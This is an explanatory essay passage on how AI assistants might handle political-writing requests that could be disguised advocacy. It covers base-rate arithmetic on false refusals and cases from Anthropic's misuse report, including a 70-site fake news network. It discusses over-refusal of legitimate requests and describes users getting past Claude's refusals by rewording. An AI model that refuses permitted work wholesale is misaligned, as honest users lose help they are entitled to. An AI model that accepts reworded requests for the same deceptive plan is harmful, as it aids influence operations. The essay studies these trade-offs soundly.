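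Anthropic's figures suggest that models have improved a lot since then. Understanding the question about Python is enough to tell that nobody will get hurt, but a model can fully understand a request for a Measure K article and still be unable to tell whether the article will have the committee's name on it.

False refusals can easily outnumber correct ones, because most people who ask for political writing presumably don't want to deceive anyone. Suppose an assistant gets 10,000 requests that resemble disguised advocacy, and 1% of them are deceptive. If it refuses 90% of the deceptive requests and 5% of the rest, it will refuse 90 deceptive requests and 495 legitimate ones. About 85% of its refusals will be wrong, and it will still fulfill 10 deceptive requests.

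The table compares this rule with others for the same 10,000 requests. The last row assumes that 30 of the 100 deceptive users openly ask to hide the sponsor or to pass off a fake as real, and that no honest user does.

| What the assistant refuses | Deceptive requests refused | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of deceptive requests, 5% of the rest | 90 | 495 |
| 90% of deceptive requests, 0.9% of the rest | 90 | 89 |
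| Everything that resembles disguised advocacy | 100 | 9,900 |
| Only requests that state the deception | 30 | 0 |

How often a refusal is wrong depends heavily on the share of deceptive requests. If that share were 10% instead of 1%, the original rule would produce 900 correct refusals and 450 wrong ones, so only a third of the refusals would be mistakes. An assistant might reasonably be stricter where abuse is common, such as on an account the company has already warned.

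The 90% and 5% figures are also optimistic, because an assistant could achieve them only if deceptive requests usually read differently from honest ones. If everyone sent the same request for a neutral 600-word article, an assistant that refused 90% of the deceptive users would also refuse 90% of the honest ones, or 8,910 people.

### Seventy fake news sites

One of the operations in Anthropic's misuse report shows how little a single request can reveal. A user had Claude write and rewrite political articles for about 70 fabricated news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic traced the operation to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, and concluded that it was probably selling influence to clients, but could not confirm who the clients were.

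The prompts specified a fixed data format, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article. Ordinary web publishers make the same demands, since software has to fit the text into a page and links can help a site's search ranking. Some prompts included a real news story to be rewritten with a political slant. An opinion magazine might ask for that too, although copying another outlet's reporting raises separate problems.

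The pattern across the account was much harder to explain innocently. The operator had the same story rewritten in opposite political directions for different audiences, and added political angles to stories that had none. The articles carried the names of journalists who didn't exist. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes, with the tone adjusted for each region.

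A reviewer who read one article at random would probably have missed even the operation's main interest. Anthropic found a heavy focus on Congo, generally in support of its government, but only 318 articles, under 4% of the total, dealt with the country.

Investigators found some of the evidence outside the account. The operator had registered the sites' domains within ten weeks and hosted them together, and most of the 250 or more fake accounts commenting on the articles were created in June and July 2025. Claude could not have learned this from the prompts. But an AI agent that both wrote and uploaded the articles would notice that 70 supposedly independent newspapers shared one publishing system.

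Reviewing accounts has limits too. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts while producing at least 300 false stories. If he divided them evenly, that was about ten per account, no more than a busy blogger might request. In another case, a Russian-speaking user supplied a radio station in the Central African Republic with scripts that mostly looked like the work of a local journalist. Anthropic first identified that network after a tip from outside researchers. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers have no accounts to review.

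Anthropic says it disrupted the network of 70 sites early, though the network had already published thousands of articles. Most of the articles drew little visible response from real readers, so Claude would have prevented very little harm by refusing to write any one of them, while banning the account affected the whole operation.

### Writing, asking, disclosing or declining

An assistant asked for a neutral Measure K article can simply write it. This serves the honest majority and the Lantern equally well. It makes most sense when the text would do little harm without a label, or when the request already includes a reliable signal, such as a headline beginning "Yes on K:".

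The assistant can also ask whose name will appear on the article. If half of the 100 deceptive users answered honestly or clumsily, the assistant could turn away 50 of them without refusing any honest user, whereas the earlier rule produced 495 false refusals. But the 9,900 honest users would have to answer a question first, and deceptive users would soon learn what to say.

OpenAI's rule against asking about intent reflects part of this problem, but it needn't stop an assistant from asking a useful question about the draft, such as "What name should go at the top?" A human copywriter would ask any client the same thing. The answer improves the explainer even if the assistant would have written it anyway, and the question might prompt a committee that hadn't thought about disclosure to consider it.

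The assistant could also include the disclosure in the article. It could put "Written and paid for by Yes on K" above the headline if it knows the sponsor, or leave a marked space for the name if it doesn't. This won't stop the Lantern, which can delete the line in a second, but anyone who deletes it can't easily call the omission an oversight.

Including a sponsor line in the draft may also prompt a reply that reveals much more than the original message did, such as "Take out the sponsor and sign it Staff reporter." The user may still have an innocent reason for removing the line. For example, the committee's banner may already run across the top of the page, so it is well worth asking why.

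Since October 2026, OpenAI has similarly turned requests for images of election interference into cartoon-like illustrations, so that people are less likely to mistake them for photographs of real events. OpenAI points out that this leaves room for social commentary. The style is also harder to remove than a caption, because it is part of the picture.

For text, the right signal depends on the format. An assistant that added "Paid for by" to everything would spoil a message test or a detector's training data.

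When a user says the piece is meant to deceive, the best response is to decline and offer an honest version. If someone wants a Lantern story that hides the committee, the assistant can offer to make the same arguments under the committee's name. An honest campaigner who hadn't thought about disclosure loses very little by accepting.

After a refusal, a user may change only the wording of the request. According to Anthropic, when Claude objected to material for a Malaysian operation and identified one document as political defamation, the user negotiated milder language and kept building towards the same result. In the Central African case, Claude refused to name real people as militants, and the user switched to claims from anonymous sources. The assistant should therefore judge a softened request in light of the original one, because removing only the word "fake" does not change the plan.

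### How cautious to be

An AI system has reason to be cautious because most readers overlook labels on advertising that looks like news, and many labels disappear when the text is copied. Drafting may therefore be the last stage at which anyone can easily prevent the deception. A model's misjudgment can also affect more articles than a human copywriter's, because a model that accepts a certain kind of request will accept it from everyone who sends it.

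The case for helping is also strong. A false refusal hurts people with few alternatives, such as a volunteer committee with no copywriter or a researcher trying to detect disguised advocacy. Such refusals left the researchers who altered vaccination articles short of examples. A professional influence operation can reword its prompts or download another model, so refusals are likely to stop amateurs more often than agencies like LKM.

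Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, which describes how the company wants its models to think and behave, suggests that Claude treat such decisions as policies by imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would be best overall. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, would cause harm.

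In the earlier example, the assistant refuses 495 honest users and 90 deceptive ones, a ratio of 5.5 to 1. The rule is worth having only if preventing one deceptive text does more good than 5.5 false refusals do harm. It does less good if deceptive users can easily find another tool.

An article about burst pipes probably doesn't meet that standard. Its facts may be true, opponents can answer it, and another unsigned article will rarely change a vote. The assistant should usually write it and include a place for the sponsor's name. A realistic fake notice from the city's election office with the wrong polling day is different, because a single copy could make people miss the vote and a correction might arrive too late. Even if nearly everyone who asked for one were a novelist, the assistant could use an invented city and an impossible date without weakening the scene.
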